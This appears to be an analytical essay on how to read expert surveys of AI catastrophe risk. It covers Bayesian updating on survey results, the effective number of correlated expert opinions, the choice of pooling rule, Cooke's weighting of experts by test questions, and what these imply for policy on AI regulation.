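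The objection therefore limits what researchers' concern can show but doesn't make it worthless. It also applies to everyone else, since no profession has a record of predicting how societies respond to machines that outperform people. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers know the subject, superforecasters know how to forecast, and no data show which matters more here. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. That is discouraging, though the analysis didn't cover predictions about how dangerous AI would be.

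### No catastrophes to learn from

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI. The forecaster can count past cases, as car insurers do, but extinction caused by AI has no precedent. She can calculate from a theory, as scientists do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one should occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and politics. Or she can ask the sceptic to trust her judgement because of her record, but success at predicting elections is weak evidence that she can predict the effects of superintelligent machines.

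Even a long record might not reveal whether a forecaster overestimates rare events, because scoring rules barely penalize that error. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they calculate that each forecaster would need to make around a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring higher under the logarithmic rule, a common way of grading probabilities. They conclude that a habit of overestimating such risks can't be detected in practice.

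That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation gives about 100,000 questions. If all the questions were about events with true probabilities between 0 and 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. A tournament could in principle have that many questions, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had only 38 resolved questions by mid-2025.

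The lack of past catastrophes is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, very low ones as much as high ones. That includes the zero in a model that leaves catastrophe out. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction forecasts to restrict people's freedom, because a government owes its citizens a justification that a forecaster's hunch can't provide. They accept such forecasts as an academic activity and think companies may find them useful.

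### What the answers reflect

Researchers' answers are evidence about the danger only if what they know affects what they say. One result from the 2023 AI Impacts survey raises doubts about whether it does. Some respondents had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning they had discussed the subject a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

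People who could hardly remember thinking about the question gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. Grace uses this as evidence that the 5% did not come from people already worried about AI responding in greater numbers, and it is good evidence of that. But the finding also makes it harder to treat the 5% as expert knowledge. These people may have been drawing on their general understanding of AI, or they may have picked a number that sounded suitably small.

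Grace doubts that respondents who write 5% mean a tiny probability. She argues that someone who thought the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that it would be strange for 5% to mean almost nothing when many other respondents wrote 10% or 50%. This argument is persuasive, but a respondent could still write 5% to mean that the risk is real and probably small, but that they can't estimate it.

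Narayanan and Kapoor suggest several reasons why estimates might be too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and a high estimate has become a sign of commitment among safety specialists. Scoring rules also play a part. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high. Scoring can't explain AI Impacts' results, because nobody scores the respondents.

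They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That may be a sensible rule for governments, but a forecaster who only looks for errors in one direction will produce a biased forecast. Researchers may, for example, underestimate the danger because their salaries depend on the field, or because few people like to think that their work could end in disaster.

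Concern ratings are weaker evidence still, because even experts on risk disagree about what words mean. Morgan describes how members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board differed by a factor of about 10,000 in the lowest probability they would call "likely".

### Updating on a survey result

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should cause. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

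new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that she lives in a high-risk world, where advanced AI is very hard to control. She then reads that, of the 1,489 AI researchers who answered some version of AI Impacts' extinction question in December 2024, 51% gave extinction at least a 10% chance. If she thinks this result had a 60% chance of occurring in a high-risk world and a 20% chance in a low-risk one, her odds triple to 3 to 99, a probability of 2.9%. If she thinks the result is ten times as likely in a high-risk world, her probability rises to 9.2%.

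| Starting probability of a high-risk world | Result three times as likely there | Result ten times as likely there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% |

These are probabilities of living in a high-risk world, not of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 50% chance in a high-risk world and a 0.1% chance in a low-risk one, the forecaster who moves from 1% to 2.9% raises her estimate of a catastrophe from 0.6% to 1.6%.

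She can't learn from a survey whether the ratio is three, ten or one. To estimate it, she has to ask how worried researchers would be if AI were safe. Films, headlines and the wording of the questions might make them fairly worried in any world, which would bring the ratio close to one. Past results also suggest a low ratio, since researchers' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2022 as in 2016, although AI had changed enormously. If their answers hardly respond to changes in AI, they may not respond much to the danger either. On the other hand, people seldom describe their own profession as a threat to humanity, so if there were nothing to worry about, it would be surprising for half of researchers to see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

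The forecast may also already reflect what the researchers know. Suppose our forecaster tripled her odds after reading arguments that AI will be hard to control, which raised her forecast from 0.34% to 1%. If researchers are worried because they read the same arguments, tripling her odds again would count those arguments twice. She should ask how much more likely the survey result is in a high-risk world, given that the arguments exist and that researchers have read them. If it is 1.2 times as likely, she should move from 1% to 1.2%.

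*Combining Overlapping Information* analyses how a decision maker should use the opinions of experts who depend on shared information. These opinions can still be useful to a forecaster who has read the same material, because she may have misjudged an argument that people with more technical knowledge would judge better. Some researchers have also seen failed experiments and unreleased models that she has not. How much the survey should change her forecast therefore depends on what she already knows. An economist who has read nothing about AI safety can learn more from it than a safety researcher can.

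### How many opinions a survey contains

The same problem arises within the survey, because respondents share arguments, training and colleagues. Suppose each of *n* answers has an error of the same typical size, and any two errors have a correlation of *c*. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. If σ² is the variance of each error, the variance of the average answer is

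(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)c)

The average of *m* independent answers would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent answers that would be just as informative:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

With an average correlation of 0.1, the 1,489 answers are equivalent to about 10 independent answers. The table compares this with the 29 AI experts who forecast the risk of extinction by 2100 in the XPT.

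| Average correlation | 29 answers are worth | 1,489 answers are worth | Limit for any number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 1,489 | None |
| 0.01 | 23 | 94 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.1, asking another 1,460 people adds only about two independent opinions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that positive dependence can seriously reduce the combined value of several sources. A follow-up paper, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), addresses the practical question in its title.

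Ignoring the dependence between researchers' opinions can produce absurd results in a Bayesian update. Suppose each worried researcher is very weak evidence, enough to multiply the odds of a high-risk world by 1.1. If 1,489 such researchers were independent, they would multiply those odds by a number with 62 digits, making a high-risk world practically certain. If they counted as ten independent researchers, they would multiply the odds by about 2.6, and a forecaster who started at 1% would move to about 2.6%.

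If there were no bias in who responded, 1,489 answers would show what AI researchers think to within about 2.5 percentage points, whatever the effective number. A correlation of 0.1 only makes their opinions a much less precise guide to the world. It doesn't mean that their estimates are too high, since a shared error could be in either direction.

Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors about AI risk are, and the spread of their answers can't show it. If a fashionable but mistaken argument raised everyone's estimate by four points, the spread would not change. Testing whether experts tend to be wrong together requires questions with known answers. Cooke and Kallen ran this test on real expert panels and could reject the assumption of independence in about half the cases, which they thought many people would find surprisingly few. They noticed that dependence tended to show up in the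 panels with the most test questions. Some of the other panels may have been just as dependent but had too few questions to show it.

Experts can share the same error. In physics, Morgan shows that for more than two decades the uncertainty ranges around the officially recommended speed of light did not include today's best value. AI forecasting may have a similar problem. In 2026, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten reported that leading forecasters, human and artificial, had underestimated AI progress every year, and mentioned that this could be treated as one large correlated failure. If so, adding more forecasters of the same kind would not have helped.

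### Three ways to pool five answers

An analyst who wants one number from a survey also has to choose how to pool the answers. Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 13.2% and their median is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives 3.5%. It converts each probability to odds, takes the fifth root of their product and converts the result back to a probability. The table also shows what happens if one expert changes her answer.

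| Pooling rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | Highest answer rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

The mean suits someone who believes one of the five experts is right but has no idea which. It is also the natural choice for calculating expected losses, because the average of the five experts' expected losses equals the expected loss calculated from their mean probability. But the expert who said 50% accounts for 10 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points, so its reliability depends mostly on her estimate.

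A median protects the result from people who answer carelessly or exaggerate to make a point. This is useful in a large anonymous survey, where nobody can check how much thought went into each answer. However, a median discards most of the information about how strongly people disagree.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. The gap between 0.1% and 1% counts about as much as the gap between 10% and 50%, because the odds rise roughly tenfold in both cases. The method also fits well with Bayes' rule. If all five experts learn something that triples their odds, it gives 9.7% whether the analyst pools their forecasts before or after they update. The arithmetic mean gives 31.4% if the analyst pools first and 23.4% if the experts update first.

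When an analyst pools forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds, a single answer of zero makes the result zero. In 2022, about a quarter of the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' five-outcome question gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero, so an analyst would have to replace those zeros with some small number. Choosing 0.0001% instead of 0.1% would cut the pooled odds by a factor of more than five.

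Writers on AI risk disagree about which rule to use. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence at about 1.6%. Bates argues that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That could be true and still be a poor guide to action. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the risk is probably tiny, but the overall chance of catastrophe is about 5.1%.

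None of the three rules is right if the experts have independent evidence. Suppose two experts start at 1%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that triples the odds. Both now estimate 2.9%, and every pooling rule gives the same figure. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by nine and estimate 8.3%. The pooled 2.9% is correct only if the two experts found the same evidence, so an analyst has to judge how much their evidence overlaps before choosing a rule.

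Morgan usually prefers to show the range of experts' judgements rather than pool them, because a combined figure may represent nobody's view if the experts have different ideas of how the world works. He particularly warns against putting pooled judgements into a non-linear model, one whose output doesn't change in proportion to its input. In Jones's model of spending on AI safety, for example, the recommended spending is zero for a risk of 0.1% and 23.2% of GDP a year for a risk of 2%. A modeller with one expert at each figure would get 11.6% by averaging the two recommendations, but about 16% by averaging the two risks and then running the model.

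### Weighting experts by test questions

All three rules count every expert equally, although some are surely better than others. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix on how the model works, traces it to his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*.

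The analyst asks each expert about quantities in her own field whose true values the analyst knows, or will soon know, and the expert does not. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range she is 90% sure contains the true value. If she is well calibrated, about nine in ten of her ranges will contain it. If only four out of ten do, she gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight, because a very wide range nearly always contains the true value but provides little information. The analyst then uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions.

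Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe how weighting experts by their answers to test questions was used during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat and in studies of public health, aviation safety and earthquake resistance. They also cite a review that cross-validated the method on 33 professional studies conducted since 2006, setting the weights with some of the test questions and checking them on the rest. Few ways of combining experts' judgments have been tested that much. Such a method is clearly needed because people's uncertainty ranges are almost always too narrow, as Morgan's summary of 21 studies covering more than 10,000 questions shows.

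If superforecasters and experts are weighted by their accuracy on test questions, the choice of questions could decide the combined forecast for an AI catastrophe. The two groups did about equally well on a broad mix of subjects in the XPT, so testing them on such a mix might lead to equal weights. The average of their median forecasts for AI-caused extinction by 2100 (0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts) would then be 1.7%. The AI experts did better on questions about AI progress, so testing on those might give them 80% of the weight and raise the average to 2.5%. There is little reason to prefer either set of questions, because accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

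Cooke's method is better suited to quantities that someone will eventually measure, such as losses from cybercrime. An analyst could test experts on last year's losses and then ask them about the effects of a new AI model. This would help estimate some of the numbers in a risk model, but not the probability of an event that has never happened.

### What the numbers are for

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) calls experts' judgements a potentially valuable addition to other forms of evidence. He thinks elicitation is worthwhile when a decision can't wait for the research that would settle the question, but warns against using it as a cheap substitute for that research. Decisions about AI seem to meet his condition on timing, since governments have to decide whether to regulate the technology long before anyone knows how dangerous it will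 become. It is much less certain that anyone has the predictive expertise he also requires.

AI Impacts' survey also differs from the interviews Morgan recommends. He gives the example of a colleague who has often driven to the airport and says the trip takes at most 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and he raises his maximum to 65. Morgan asks for the best estimate last so that it doesn't anchor the other answers. In real interviews, he often brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can mention studies that contradict the expert. AI Impacts' respondents spend about 15 minutes on a questionnaire, with no interviewer to help them recall relevant evidence. Morgan also chooses experts to cover all the main schools of thought, whereas AI Impacts aims to measure how common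 each opinion is.

Grace gives two reasons for collecting researchers' estimates, though she doesn't claim they are reliable forecasts. First, people often used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. Second, governments can't avoid guessing about the future, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology relies on a guess about its benefits and harms. She prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She considers the figures rough, and thinks the best response is often to analyze the risks urgently rather than to act on the exact numbers.

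Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' answers. They think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, on which forecasters can build a track record. They want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development and expect such restrictions to increase existential risk.

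In the comments on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, a reader, Aryeh Englander, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. He supported policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. This is a fair criticism of the essay, which leaves the argument against restrictions to a later instalment.

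Grace and her critics reach different conclusions, but neither side would trust a calculation based on the 5% figure. They disagree about who has to justify their position. Narayanan and Kapoor want people who favour restrictions to justify their probabilities first. Grace's second point implies that people who favour going ahead also rely on probabilities, which they usually haven't written down.

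In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions and economic forecasts as weak signals. This is one reason they prefer planning for scenarios to arguing over probabilities. Some preparations are worthwhile in almost any scenario, such as hiring technical experts, building the capacity to test AI systems and tracking what those systems can do. Other measures make sense only if powerful AI is close, and governments should state that assumption openly and set conditions for reconsidering those measures. One suggested condition is that AI automates more than half of AI research.

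They also see the danger of taking precaution too far. Even a remote catastrophe can seem to justify any amount of spending, while the harms of bad regulation, such as research that never happens, are hard to measure. Scenario planning is enough to justify cheap measures that help in most futures. Justifying an expensive measure, such as a pause in training new models, still requires rough probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues find few methods for assigning them to scenarios of catastrophic AI risk.

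Detailed scenarios can also inflate people's estimates, as mentioning loss of control seems to have done in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Morgan's *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* lists concerns about scenarios, and in an earlier talk he cautions that people judge how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind.

### What leaving concern out implies

A forecaster who leaves catastrophe out of her model because she distrusts surveys is in effect assigning it a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no evidence can change a zero. Even a survey in which every researcher expected disaster would not affect her forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to unsupported probabilities applies to this zero as well.

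An economist can avoid assigning catastrophe a probability of zero by stating that her forecast assumes no catastrophe. This is honest, and it may be the best choice if she has nothing to add about the risk. Morgan's estimate of the drive to the airport also assumes normal conditions, with no major accidents, ice storms or terrorist attacks. Such a forecast is useful for planning an ordinary trip, but not for deciding whether to buy insurance.

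Policy decisions have the same difficulty. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's test, governments would adopt only measures that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They would therefore reject every measure whose only benefit is to reduce that risk, however cheap it is, just as a homeowner using the same test would not buy fire insurance. The test would often lead to the same decisions as assuming the risk is zero, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it is.

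An analyst can sometimes do without a precise risk estimate by calculating how high the risk must be for a measure to be worth adopting. Suppose a safety measure costs 0.2% of output and removes a fifth of the risk of a catastrophe that would halve output. Its expected benefit is the risk × 50% × 1/5, which exceeds the cost if the risk is above 2%. For the five experts who gave between 0.1% and 50%, all three pooling rules produce a figure above 2%, so the choice of pooling rule doesn't matter here. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1% would reject the measure. If she tripled her odds because of a survey, she would reach 2.9% and accept it, but if she had already counted the researchers' arguments and moved only to 1.2%, she would still reject it.
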